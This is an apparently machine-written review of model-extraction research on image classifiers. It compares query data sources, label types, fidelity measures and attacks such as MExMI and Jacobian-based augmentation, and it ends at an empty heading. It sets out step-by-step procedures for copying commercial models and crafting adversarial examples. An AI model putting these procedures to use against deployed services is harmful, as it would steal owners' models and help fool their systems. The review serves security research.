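# Choice of query data for training stolen surrogate models

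## How a surrogate is trained from queries, and what data an attacker may hold

Model extraction, also known as model stealing, is an attack that copies a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and recording the answers. Many companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. For example, a customer uploads a photograph and the service returns the name of the object in it. The customer never sees the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its design or its training data, but the answers alone can be enough to train an imitation. The model under attack is called the victim model, and the imitation is called the surrogate model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), also lists "target", "oracle" and "mentor" for the victim, and "substitute", "knockoff" and "student" for the surrogate.

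The basic procedure is short:

1. The attacker collects or makes a set of inputs.
2. The attacker sends each input to the victim (one such exchange is a query) and records the answer.
3. The inputs, paired with the victim's answers, become a labelled training set.
4. The attacker trains a network of their own on that set in the ordinary way.

More careful attackers repeat this loop several times and use the current surrogate to choose the next inputs, for instance those on which it is least certain. This is active learning, which researchers first developed to reduce human labelling. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs, gives two conditions for extraction: the attacker can query the model repeatedly, and the answers are specific enough to learn from. Stealing the model file from a server counts as a different attack, since it requires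 neither queries nor a surrogate.

So the victim labels the examples, as human annotators do in ordinary training. The attacker has to supply the inputs, and attacks differ greatly in where those inputs come from.

Most of the evidence concerns images. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of which attack image classifiers, models that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. They judged the work on text, graphs and other data too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate an attack.

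### Hard and soft labels

Services differ in how much they return. A hard label names only the most likely class, such as "cat". A soft label gives a probability for every class, such as 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for fox. Some attacks also assume that the service returns an explanation, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the answer.

The difference matters because of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For one input and $K$ possible classes the usual loss is the cross-entropy

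$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log \hat{p}_k$$

where $p_k$ is the victim's probability for class $k$ and $\hat{p}_k$ is the surrogate's. With a hard label, $p_k$ is 1 for the named class and 0 for all the others, so only one term of the sum survives. With a soft label every term counts, and a single query also carries the information that this particular cat looks somewhat like a dog and hardly at all like a fox.

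Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on image classifiers. They report that every paper that compared soft labels (class probabilities) with hard labels (the top class alone) got a better surrogate from soft labels. *ADS-C* (2026) supports this finding with a defence that always returns the model's real top class but distorts the probabilities around it. At one setting, agreement between surrogate and victim fell from 0.83 to 0.52 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and from 0.49 to 0.31 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Because the defence never changed the top class, the drop must have come from the distorted probabilities.

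### Accuracy, fidelity and transferability

The attacker's goal determines what makes a good copy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that does the same task as the victim model without paying the owner's fees, and would welcome one that does it better. An attacker doing reconnaissance studies the copy in order to attack the original, so the copy should reproduce the original's behavior, including its mistakes.

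Take a test set of $N$ inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$. Write $f(x)$ for the class that the victim names and $\hat{f}(x)$ for the class that the surrogate names, and let $\#\{\cdot\}$ stand for the number of inputs $x_i$ that meet the condition in braces. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\#\{\hat{f}(x_i)=y_i\}}{N} \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{\#\{\hat{f}(x_i)=f(x_i)\}}{N}$$

Fidelity needs no true labels, which means that an attacker can estimate it on any inputs they are willing to spend queries on.

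Ten test images are enough to show how the two measures differ. Suppose the victim classifies images 1 to 8 correctly and gets 9 and 10 wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. Three possible surrogates score as follows.

| Surrogate | Images it gets wrong | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: same two errors as the victim, with the same wrong answers | 9, 10 | 80% | 100% |
| B: no errors | none | 100% | 80% |
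| C: two errors of its own | 1, 2 | 80% | 60% |

Judged by accuracy alone, A and C are equally good copies, although C disagrees with the victim on four images out of ten.

Real surrogates can look a lot like B. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues used 45,000 queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 93.61% accurate. Their surrogate was 96.67% accurate. It probably had a head start, because it began as a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public photograph collection, while the victim was trained from scratch. The surrogate's fidelity was 93.50%. It gave the victim's answer on 98.44% of the images the victim classified correctly, but on only 21.13% of those the victim misclassified. Because mistakes are much harder to copy than correct answers, the victim's accuracy is a rough ceiling on fidelity, and accurate victims are easier to copy faithfully.

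Transferability is the measure for attackers who want to fool the victim. An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a model misclassify it. The attacker crafts such inputs against the surrogate, whose weights are open to inspection, and then tries them on the victim. If $x_i'$ is an altered copy of $x_i$ with $\hat{f}(x_i') \neq \hat{f}(x_i)$, then

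$$\text{transferability} = \frac{\#\{f(x_i')\neq f(x_i)\}}{N}$$

Published values are close to useless for comparing attacks, because a larger alteration fools the victim more easily and there is no standard size. Among the 12 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues checked in their 47-paper survey, the maximum alteration ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Accuracy and fidelity have agreed definitions, but many papers don't report fidelity, and an accuracy figure means little without the victim's accuracy for comparison.

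### Counting queries

Most papers report efficiency as a raw number of queries, which can mean either the query budget or the number of queries the attack needs. The budget is an external limit set by the attacker's money, a daily cap or a monitoring system that blocks suspicious customers. The number needed is how many queries it takes before the surrogate stops improving. Papers often report only a chosen maximum, so the attack may have needed fewer. The reported number can also be too low, because some attacks use a separate set of victim-labelled inputs to check the surrogate's progress, and those queries should ideally be counted too.

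A raw query count also doesn't account for the difficulty of the task. Ten thousand queries are a lot for a victim trained on 5,000 examples but very few for one trained on a million. Both 2025 surveys therefore divide the number of queries by the size of the victim's training set. A ratio below 1 means the attacker labelled fewer examples than the owner did. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 1,000 queries give a ratio of 0.02, 45,000 give 0.9, and the 20 million that some data-free attacks use give 400.

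In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues preferred to measure efficiency by queries per weight of the victim model. But an owner may pick a network far larger than the task requires, which makes an attack look misleadingly efficient. Queries per training sample adds information to the raw query count only when the victims' datasets differ. In the larger survey, 38 of the 47 papers describe attacks on CIFAR-10 models, and queries per training sample ranks those attacks exactly as the raw count does.

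### Four assumptions about the attacker's data

Oliynyk and colleagues sort the 47 papers into four categories by the data the attacker starts with. A service that recognises faces can serve as the example victim for all four.

| Category in the survey | Plainer name | What the attacker holds | For a face recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | In-distribution data | Samples from the distribution behind the victim's training data, including the training set itself | Photographs from the owner's own collection |
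| Problem-domain | In-domain data | Real data for the same task from a different source | Faces from some other collection |
| Non-problem-domain | Unrelated data | Real data collected for another task | Photographs of cars, furniture and landscapes |
| Data-free | Generated inputs | No real data for training the surrogate | Random noise, or pictures from an image generator |

From the first row to the third, the attacker knows progressively less about the victim's task. Generated inputs do not fit neatly on that scale because they can be anything from noise to a realistic synthetic face. For this reason, the 2023 survey does not specify whether artificial data makes an attacker stronger or weaker than unrelated photographs do.

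This sorting allows fair comparison. An attack that reaches 90% accuracy with the victim's own training images has not beaten one that reaches 85% with random photographs, since it started with a large advantage. Oliynyk and colleagues also separate attacks by the kind of answer the victim returns and by whether surrogate and victim share an architecture, which gives 24 combinations. No combination has more than 11 papers and a quarter have none, so strictly like-for-like comparisons are rare.

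*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a broader survey, divides attacks into two categories, data-based and data-free, rather than four. It distinguishes them by whether the attacker has prior access to the victim's training data, yet it classifies as data-based an attack that needs only unrelated natural images. This split is too coarse for studying what the data contributes, because it groups an attacker who has the victim's training data with one who has only downloaded unrelated images.

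### Where the categories blur

*Held-out halves of one dataset.* Researchers often split a standard dataset in two, train the victim on one half and give the other half to the attacker. The attacker then holds none of the victim's training images, but all the images come from the same source and were selected and processed in the same way. The 2023 survey reserved "original data" for the actual training set. The 47-paper survey also counts held-out halves as original, because they are much closer to the training data than anything an outsider would collect. That seems right. A result from a held-out half shows what an attacker could do with a near-perfect sample of the owner's data, and it probably overstates what an attacker could do with images gathered elsewhere.

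*Public datasets that share classes with the victim's.* A large general photograph collection contains cats and trucks, and so does CIFAR-10. Some researchers delete the shared categories before the attack. Others keep them and report the size of the overlap, which is arguably more realistic, since an attacker would have no reason to discard useful pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues classed all such attacks as using non-problem-domain data because more than half of the samples in each were unrelated. Under this generous threshold, an attack could count as using unrelated data even if a large minority of its queries showed objects the victim was built to recognise, and those queries may account for much of the attack's success.

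*Generators that learned from real data.* Some authors use "data-free" for an attack that uses no real data at any stage. Others mean only that the surrogate's training set contains no real data, so the attacker may still train an image generator on real photographs and query the victim with its output. Thesia and Suthar (2026) call the attack in *DiMEx* data-free, although its queries come from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on an enormous number of real pictures. The data-free attack in *Attackers Can Do Better* also relies on Stable Diffusion. Oliynyk and colleagues adopt the looser meaning but concede the main objection to it, that an attacker who needs unrelated photographs to train a generator has the same data requirement as one who sends those photographs to the victim directly.

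Real data can also reach the surrogate through pre-trained weights. A surrogate that starts from ImageNet weights has already learned from real images, whatever queries the attacker sends to the victim. Of the 47 papers, 29 do not state what weights the surrogate started from, so a reader cannot tell how much of its accuracy came from the queries. Of the other 18, nine trained the surrogate from scratch, seven used pre-trained weights and two tried both.

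### Which assumptions researchers have studied

Both 2025 surveys tabulate the papers by assumption. Many papers test more than one assumption, so the column totals add up to more than the number of papers.

| Attacker's data | 44-paper survey | 47-paper survey |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 15 | 17 |
| In-domain | 8 | 4 |
| Unrelated | 19 | 17 |
| Generated only | 14 | 15 |

These are counts of the entries in each survey's table. The percentages in the text of the 44-paper survey (33% original, 18% problem-domain, 49% non-problem-domain and 27% artificial) differ slightly from its table, but the smallest group is the same. The number of in-domain papers drops from eight to four because the surveys classify papers differently. Four papers that the smaller survey lists under in-domain data, among other categories, appear in the larger one under original data and without the in-domain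 label. The 44-paper survey also counts an attack as needing original data even when such data makes up less than 5% of what the attacker uses, which further raises its count for original data.

In-domain data comes last on either count. This is partly because an attack that works from almost nothing threatens more services and so makes a more striking result, while an attack with the owner's data gives defenders a worst case to test against. An attack with in-domain data has neither advantage. Yet Oliynyk and colleagues think it may be the most practical case for image classifiers, and *Attackers Can Do Better* gives the reason that pictures of most things are now easy to find. Jagielski and colleagues add that someone who steals a classifier in order to use it presumably has images to classify, which can serve as queries. Outside image classification, *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning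 Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) assumes an attacker who takes over one sensor device in the field and sends its readings to the central model. This attacker has no access to the training data but has a steady supply of real inputs for the task.

Designers of data-free attacks disagree about how widely realistic data is unavailable to attackers. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) assumes an attacker has none, because a semantically and statistically similar dataset can rarely be found online. Thesia and Suthar claim only that public substitutes are missing in specialised fields such as medical and industrial imaging. Their narrower claim is more convincing. A statistical match to the victim's data is a much stricter requirement than being in the same domain, which any collection of faces would meet if the victim was trained on faces. For a rare type of medical scan, there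 may be no collection besides the victim's. Oliynyk and colleagues list how much usable data real attackers can get as an open question.

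## Real data for the victim's task

An attacker with real images for the victim's task may have got them from the victim's own training set or gathered them elsewhere. Oliynyk and colleagues compared these two cases in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They changed only the images and kept the victim, the surrogate's architecture and the number of queries the same.

### The same victim, queried with two datasets

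The victims were three CIFAR-10 classifiers. One was a SimpleNet, a plain network with about 5 million weights, which reached 91.76% accuracy. The other two were ResNet-34s, a deeper design with about 21 million weights. The one that started from random weights reached 93.61%, and the one that started from ImageNet weights reached 97.14%.

They trained 180 surrogates against each victim, varying the architecture (SimpleNet, ResNet-18 or ResNet-34), the data source, the query budget (five sizes from 1,000 to 45,000) and how the attacker chose the queries. The victims returned only hard labels. The ResNet surrogates started from ImageNet weights, and the SimpleNet surrogates were trained from scratch.

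The attacker's in-distribution data were 45,000 images from CIFAR-10's training set. The in-domain data were another 45,000 images from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes and image size but consists mostly of shrunken ImageNet photographs. A third source, generated images, did worse than either. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 surrogates when the attacker picked queries at random; the victim's own accuracy was 93.61%.

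| Queries | CIFAR-10 images | CINIC-10 images | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.31% | 71.32% | 11.0 |
| 5,000 | 89.11% | 82.19% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 92.01% | 84.83% | 7.2 |
| 20,000 | 93.35% | 87.32% | 6.0 |
| 45,000 | 95.29% | 89.43% | 5.9 |

The gap looks larger in queries than in accuracy. The attacker needed 45,000 CINIC-10 images to match the result from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, nine times as many. Still, the in-domain attacker ended about four points below the victim, with fewer labels than the owner had used. Copycat CNN, the only earlier in-domain attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier in the comparison, used 269,000 queries to reach 90.00%.

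The source of the images mattered much more than the method used to select queries. When Oliynyk and colleagues added active learning or similar methods, accuracy with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries rose from 82.31% to 84.51%. With CINIC-10, the gain was never much more than one percentage point.

The surrogate's starting weights mattered a great deal, at least for small query budgets. A SimpleNet surrogate trained from scratch on 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries was 50.41% accurate, against 82.31% for the pre-trained ResNet-18. The two networks also differ in design, so pre-training may not explain the whole difference. But the top row of the table is for an attacker who has a good public network as well as a thousand pictures. Pre-training may also have favoured CINIC-10, since its ImageNet photographs may include some that the surrogate was pre-trained on.

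The query budgets also leave out the 5,000 images the attacker used to tune each surrogate's settings. If the victim labels those too, an attack with a 1,000-query budget takes 6,000 queries.

### How a surrogate overtakes its victim

The CIFAR-10 surrogate in the bottom row of the table is more accurate than the model it copied. So is the ResNet-34 surrogate from the previous section, which has 96.67% accuracy and 93.50% fidelity. Converting the published percentages into counts over the 10,000 test images shows how these two figures are compatible.

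| | Victim right (9,361 images) | Victim wrong (639 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate right | 9,215 | 452 |
| Surrogate repeats the victim's wrong answer | – | 135 |
| Surrogate wrong in its own way | 146 | 52 |

Accuracy counts the images in the first row, 9,215 + 452. Fidelity counts the 9,215 images that both models classified correctly and the 135 on which the surrogate repeated the victim's mistake. The 452 images on which the surrogate corrected the victim therefore raised its accuracy and lowered its fidelity.

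A surrogate trained only on the victim's answers can be right where the victim is wrong, probably because those answers contain few of the victim's mistakes. Networks usually label their own training images almost perfectly. In *ML-Doctor*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) trained 20 image classifiers to serve as victims, and every one scored 100% on its training set. An attacker who queries with such images therefore gets back nearly the true labels. The surrogate is never trained on the test images that the victim gets wrong, and with a better starting point it labels most of them correctly.

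The CINIC-10 results fit this explanation. A victim makes more mistakes on pictures from an unfamiliar source, and the surrogate learns some of those mistakes. No surrogate trained on randomly chosen CINIC-10 queries was more accurate than its victim. For the victim with 93.61% accuracy, the best surrogate reached 90.15%.

### Whether the victim's accuracy caps fidelity

To see how firm a limit the victim's accuracy sets, as Oliynyk and colleagues conclude it does, let $a$ be that accuracy, $c$ the share of the victim's correct answers that the surrogate reproduces, and $w$ the share of its wrong answers that the surrogate reproduces. Then

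$$\text{fidelity} = a\,c + (1-a)\,w$$

For the surrogate just described, this is $0.9361 \times 0.9844 + 0.0639 \times 0.2113 = 0.935$. In all three cases where surrogate and victim shared an architecture, $c$ was far above $w$:

| Victim | Accuracy | Correct answers reproduced | Wrong answers reproduced | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 94.83% | 43.57% | 90.61% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 98.44% | 21.13% | 93.50% |
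| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 97.14% | 98.18% | 51.40% | 96.84% |

If $c$ and $w$ stay put, fidelity rises with $a$, but nothing in the formula stops it there. Fidelity exceeds $a$ whenever

$$(1-a)\,w > a\,(1-c)$$

that is, whenever the surrogate repeats more of the victim's mistakes than it loses of the victim's correct answers. The from-scratch ResNet-34's surrogate repeated 135 mistakes and lost 146 correct answers, so it stayed under the supposed cap by 11 images in 10,000.

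Other surrogates had fidelity higher than their victim's accuracy. In the same study, a ResNet-34 copy of the SimpleNet victim had 91.95% fidelity, while the victim had 91.76% accuracy. One victim Liu and colleagues trained, a classifier of small clothing pictures from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, was 90.9% accurate, and its surrogate agreed with it on 92.7% of the same test images.

Pape, Däubener and colleagues (2023) give the clearest counterexamples in *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models*. They trained victims on half of CIFAR-10 or half of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and let the attacker query them with the other half for hard labels. With a single network as the surrogate, fidelity exceeded the victim's accuracy in 10 of 12 cases. They measured accuracy on one half of the test set and fidelity on the other, so the smallest differences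 (such as 93.72% against 93.7%) are not meaningful. The split is less likely to explain the result for the smallest SVHN victim, which was 88.5% accurate and whose surrogate matched it on 91.06% of images.

A more accurate victim is not always easier to copy. SimpleNet surrogates trained from scratch on 45,000 CINIC-10 queries reached 86.38% fidelity against the SimpleNet victim, 85.98% against the from-scratch ResNet-34 and only 81.73% against the pre-trained ResNet-34, which was the most accurate of the three. Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to train the surrogate the same way as the victim, either from scratch or from public weights. The victim's accuracy is therefore a fair guide to how faithful a well-equipped surrogate will be, but not a strict cap.

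### Whether harder data makes a better attack

An attacker without the victim's data has to test the surrogate on held-out images from their own collection, which can give a very inaccurate estimate of its accuracy on the victim's task. For ResNet-18 surrogates of the victim with 93.61% accuracy, accuracy on the attacker's own CINIC-10 images and on the CIFAR-10 test set compares as follows.

| CINIC-10 queries | Accuracy the attacker sees | Accuracy on the victim's task |
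|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64.30% | 71.32% |
| 5,000 | 68.36% | 82.19% |
| 10,000 | 70.25% | 84.83% |
| 20,000 | 70.23% | 87.32% |
| 45,000 | 71.02% | 89.43% |

With generated images, the attacker instead overestimated the attack's success, measuring 95.08% when the true figure was 77.10%. Oliynyk and colleagues attribute both results to the complexity of the data. They argue that CINIC-10 is harder than CIFAR-10, so an attacker who uses it underestimates the attack, while the generated images are simpler and lead to an overestimate. They add that harder in-domain data produces better surrogates than simpler in-domain data, and advise attackers to look for data at least as complex as the victim's.

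The measurements are useful, but there is little evidence for the explanation that more complex data produces better surrogates. It is based on one harder dataset and one simpler one, which also differ in that one is real and the other generated. CIFAR-10 is simpler than CINIC-10 by the same measure, yet it produced the best surrogates at every budget. Closeness to the victim's data, unlike complexity, would correctly rank all three sources.

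CINIC-10 may not be as hard as those scores suggest. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) introduced the dataset in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, where an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the true labels reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 71% for the surrogate. Some of that difference comes from the amount of training data, since each of the three parts of CINIC-10 has 90,000 images and the attacker used at most 45,000. Much of the rest probably comes from the victim, which mislabels images unlike those it trained on and passes the errors to the surrogate. In that case, a low score on the attacker's own images measures how far they are from the victim's data. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how classifiers perform on unfamiliar data, also uses CINIC-10 as a distribution shift from CIFAR-10.

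Another problem with the pair is that CINIC-10 contains CIFAR-10. Darlow and colleagues included all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images among its 270,000, with 20,000 in each part. A random draw of 45,000 would include about 10,000 of them, and many or all of those could be the victim's own training images. *Accuracy on the Line* drops these images to keep the two datasets apart. Oliynyk and colleagues do not mention doing so, although in their later survey of 47 papers they tell researchers to check for this kind of overlap.

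It is hard to tell how much the overlap helped, if there was any. In the first table, 10,000 CIFAR-10 queries gave 92.01%, which is higher than the result for 45,000 CINIC-10 queries. If the CINIC-10 queries included 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the other 35,000 must have made the surrogate worse. That is possible, since Darlow and colleagues describe the added images as noisier, with an occasional cow or goat among the deer. The file names in CINIC-10 record where each image came from, so anyone repeating the attack could check whether there was overlap and how much it helped.

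A fair test of the complexity claim needs at least two real in-domain datasets that differ in difficulty and share no images with the victim's dataset. These could be the ImageNet part of CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10.2, a set of 12,000 new images collected by closely following the original CIFAR-10 procedure.

Between 10,000 and 45,000 queries, the accuracy that the CINIC-10 attacker measured on their own images rose by less than one point, while true accuracy rose by 4.6 points. An attacker relying only on that measurement would probably have stopped buying queries too early.

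### Actual training images against fresh ones

The CIFAR-10 attacker in *Attackers Can Do Better* had two advantages over the CINIC-10 attacker: images from the right distribution, and images used to train the victim. Xiao, Ye and colleagues separated the two in *MExMI* (2022) and found that using the victim's training images added only about two percentage points of fidelity. They trained a victim on the first 25,000 CIFAR-10 training images and attacked it with three pools of 25,000 images. Fidelity was 90.32% when none of the pool came from the victim's training set, 91.29% when half did, and 92.30% when all of it did.

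They then built an attack to exploit this. MExMI combines extraction with membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a particular sample was in a model's training set. Such guesses work because models tend to be more confident about samples they trained on. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker sends 2,000 images from a large pool to the victim and records the soft labels.
2. From the answers the attacker builds a classifier that guesses which images the victim trained on.
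3. The surrogate trains on the answered images, and those judged to be training images count five times as much in the loss.
4. The attacker applies the classifier to the surrogate's outputs for the rest of the pool, which costs no queries, and drops the images that look unfamiliar.
5. Active learning picks the next 2,000 images from what remains, and the cycle repeats until the attacker has spent 16,000 queries.
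6. In a last step, the surrogate also trains on suspected training images that the attacker never sent.

The main victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 96.10% accuracy. The pool held 150,000 images: all 50,000 of the victim's training images and 100,000 from a shrunken ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues also varied the share of training images while keeping the pool's size fixed. The fidelity results follow.

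| Share of the pool from the victim's training set | Active learning alone | MExMI without the last step | Full MExMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.30% | 77.40% | 79.11% |
| A quarter | 81.07% | 89.99% | 92.91% |
| A third | 82.93% | 90.14% | 94.07% |

With a third of the pool from the training set, MExMI added 11 points. It did slightly better than plain active learning on a pool of only training images, which reached 93.66%. When the victim returned only its top score, MExMI still reached 91.00%.

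The 11-point difference cannot be attributed to membership alone, because every CIFAR-10 image in the main experiment's pool was a training image and everything else came from ImageNet. A filter that only recognised CIFAR-10 pictures would have made much the same selection. The test with three pools of 25,000 separates the effect of membership from the effect of choosing the right kind of image, and in that test membership was worth two points.

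Liu and colleagues found the opposite effect. They split each of four image datasets into quarters, trained victims on one quarter, and gave the attacker either a sample of that quarter or all of another quarter. Overall, surrogates trained on the new images agreed with the victim more often. They suggest this is because a victim is overconfident about images it trained on, putting nearly all the probability on one class, so the soft label carries little more information than a hard one.

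That mechanism is plausible, and it would matter most for victims that have memorised their data. Their victims had done so, and one was 100% accurate on its training images but 52.4% accurate on new ones. However, the sample of training images covered only 70% of the victim's quarter of the data, so for Fashion-MNIST the attacker had 12,250 training images against 17,500 fresh ones. The smaller number of queries alone could explain the result. Xiao and colleagues used equal pools, so their result is better evidence, although it comes from a single victim.

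Liu and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.821 between success at membership inference and success at extraction across their victims. The models most vulnerable to membership inference tended to be the hardest to copy, so MExMI's filter should work best on victims that are already difficult to extract.

Whether membership helps or hurts, its effect seems small. The gap between CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 queries was six to eleven points. If membership accounts for about two of those points, most of the gap comes from having images of the same kind as the victim's.

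### A held-out share of the owner's dataset

Since fresh images from the right distribution do nearly as well, researchers can give the attacker a held-out share of a dataset without weakening the attack much. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) did this outside the usual photograph benchmarks in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*. They trained each victim on 60% of a dataset, gave the attacker 20% and tested on the remaining 20%.

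Even with this near-perfect data, the results depended heavily on the task. Two standard attacks copied a chest X-ray classifier with about 96% fidelity but a breast ultrasound classifier with only about 81%. On three prediction tasks with census records, fidelity ranged from roughly 85% to almost 100%. The surrogate always had the same architecture as the victim, which favors the attacker.

Baltz and colleagues also tested how much surrogates with high fidelity can differ in their predictions. They made thousands of slightly different versions of each surrogate using dropout, which switches off a small random share of a network's units. All versions of the X-ray surrogate stayed near 96% fidelity, but for at least 30% of the test images, at least one version disagreed with the original surrogate. At higher dropout rates, this share exceeded 70%.

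Those percentages make the disagreement look larger than it is, because each counts an image as disputed if even one of 5,000 versions labels it differently, so the total grows with the number of versions. No single version differed from the original surrogate on more than 4.35% of the images. That difference is minor for an attacker who wants a working X-ray classifier. It matters more to one who wants to predict the victim's output on a particular patient's image, because two copies with the same fidelity may give different answers.

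## Expanding a small seed set with synthetic variants

An attacker with a seed set of only a hundred suitable pictures can still send thousands of queries by slightly altering each picture and sending the altered copies too. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known way to choose the alterations. The researchers assumed a victim model that returns only hard labels and an attacker who knows nothing about its design or training data. They had also tried querying with random noise, but the surrogates failed to learn from it, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the victim was built for.

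### The augmentation rule

Jacobian-based dataset augmentation uses the current surrogate to decide how to alter each picture. A classifier turns pixel values into one probability per class. Its Jacobian for a picture is a table with a row for each class and a column for each pixel, where each entry is the rate at which that class's probability changes as that pixel gets brighter. For a 28-by-28 grayscale digit and ten classes, the table has 10 rows and 784 columns. Computing the Jacobian requires the model's weights, so the attacker can compute it for the surrogate but not for the victim.

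Let $f(x)$ be the class the victim named for picture $x$, and $\hat{p}_{f(x)}$ the surrogate's probability for that class. The altered copy is

$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x\, \hat{p}_{f(x)}(x)\right)$$

Here $\nabla_x\, \hat{p}_{f(x)}(x)$ is the row of the Jacobian for the victim's label, and $\operatorname{sgn}$ replaces each entry with +1, 0 or −1. The step size $\lambda$ was 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

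Suppose the victim labelled a picture "7", and three of its pixels have values 0.20, 0.80 and 0.50. If the surrogate's probability for "7" rises when the first and third get brighter and falls when the second does, the copy has values 0.30, 0.70 and 0.60. The rule changes the other 781 pixels in the same way. The attacker then sends the copy to the victim. If the victim still answers "7", its "7" class extends at least as far as the copy. If it answers "1", a boundary of the "7" class lies somewhere between the two pictures. The attacker does this for every picture in the set, adds the copies and their labels to the set, retrains the surrogate and uses its new slopes for the next round.

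As written, the rule makes the surrogate more confident of the victim's label. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) and *MAZE* (2020), a later paper on generated queries, instead describe the attack with the slope of the loss. The loss for class $c$ is $-\log \hat{p}_c$, and its slope has the opposite sign to that of $\hat{p}_c$ at every pixel, so their version pushes each picture away from its class and towards a boundary.

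Papernot and colleagues found that reversing the step direction every three rounds, by flipping the sign of $\lambda$, raised the surrogate's fidelity to a digit classifier from 78.01% to 89.28%. They suspect that repeated steps in one direction push pixels past black or white, so their values have to be clipped back into range.

### From 100 pictures to 6,400 queries

Each round doubles the set, so 100 seeds become 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200 and then 6,400 pictures after six rounds:

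$$100 \times 2^6 = 6{,}400$$

Each round doubles the set, and the victim labels only the new half, so the total number of queries equals the size of the set. Ten rounds would take 102,400 queries, about twice the 50,000 digits the owner used for training. A paid service would charge for every query, and the provider would probably notice the volume.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, therefore stopped the doubling after a few rounds. From then on, they altered only a fixed number of pictures per round, drawn at random from the current set by reservoir sampling, a procedure that gives every item in a list the same chance. With $n$ seeds, $\sigma$ rounds of doubling, $\rho$ rounds in all and $\kappa$ pictures in each later round, the number of queries is

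$$n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$$

With sampling, doubling 100 seeds three times and then adding 400 pictures in each of seven further rounds takes 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries. Fidelity was 82.90%, compared with 89.28% for alternating steps without sampling. Cutting the queries by a factor of 28 lowered fidelity by about six points, which suggests that most of the 100,000 variants were redundant.

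### A poor copy that fools the victim

For their main test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, to an online service called MetaMind. The service trained a classifier with 94.97% accuracy and returned only labels. The two seed sets were 150 digits from MNIST's test set and 100 digits that the researchers drew with a laptop trackpad. The surrogates' accuracy rose as follows.

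| Rounds of augmentation | 100 hand-drawn seeds | 150 MNIST seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 24.9% |
| 2 | 29.8% | 65.4% |
| 4 | 40.6% | 80.4% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 79.2% |
| 6 | 67.0% | 81.2% |

They give the cost as 6,400 queries, which fits the hand-drawn set. Six doublings of 150 seeds would make 9,600.

Neither surrogate is much use as a digit reader, but that wasn't the aim. Papernot and colleagues state that the technique is "not designed to maximize" accuracy. They wanted adversarial examples that transfer to the victim, and by that measure both surrogates did well. With every pixel shifted by up to 0.3, the victim misclassified 84.24% of the digits altered against the MNIST-seeded surrogate and 78.72% of those altered against the hand-drawn one. (About 5% would have been wrong without any alteration.)

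So a surrogate that misread a third of all digits was nearly as useful for fooling the victim as one that misread a fifth. The attacker needs to know which pixel changes push a given picture out of its class. The surrogate's gradients can indicate those changes roughly correctly even when many of its decision boundaries are in the wrong place. A shift of 0.3 at every pixel is also large enough that the attack can work despite considerable error in the gradients.

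A small number of queries was enough to attack simple victim models. The group trained digit classifiers, each about 92% accurate, on Amazon's and Google's services, then attacked them using surrogates trained on a set expanded from 100 seeds. Each surrogate was either a neural network or a logistic regression, which is a much simpler linear classifier. The table shows the share of altered digits that each victim misclassified.

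| Queries | Amazon, network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with alternating steps and sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression, which helps to explain why 800 queries were enough to attack it.

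A more accurate surrogate probably does produce adversarial examples that transfer better, though an inaccurate one is often good enough. Papernot and colleagues claim that there is "no strong correlation" between a surrogate's accuracy and its transferability, based on three surrogates of a traffic-sign classifier. Two began with 1,000 seeds and reached 71.42% accuracy, while the third began with 500 and reached 60.12%, yet it fooled the victim at least as often. But in their own MNIST results for nine network designs, the correlation between accuracy and transferability is about 0.88, and it is still 0.81 without the design that matched the victim's.

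### Real seeds against synthetic variants

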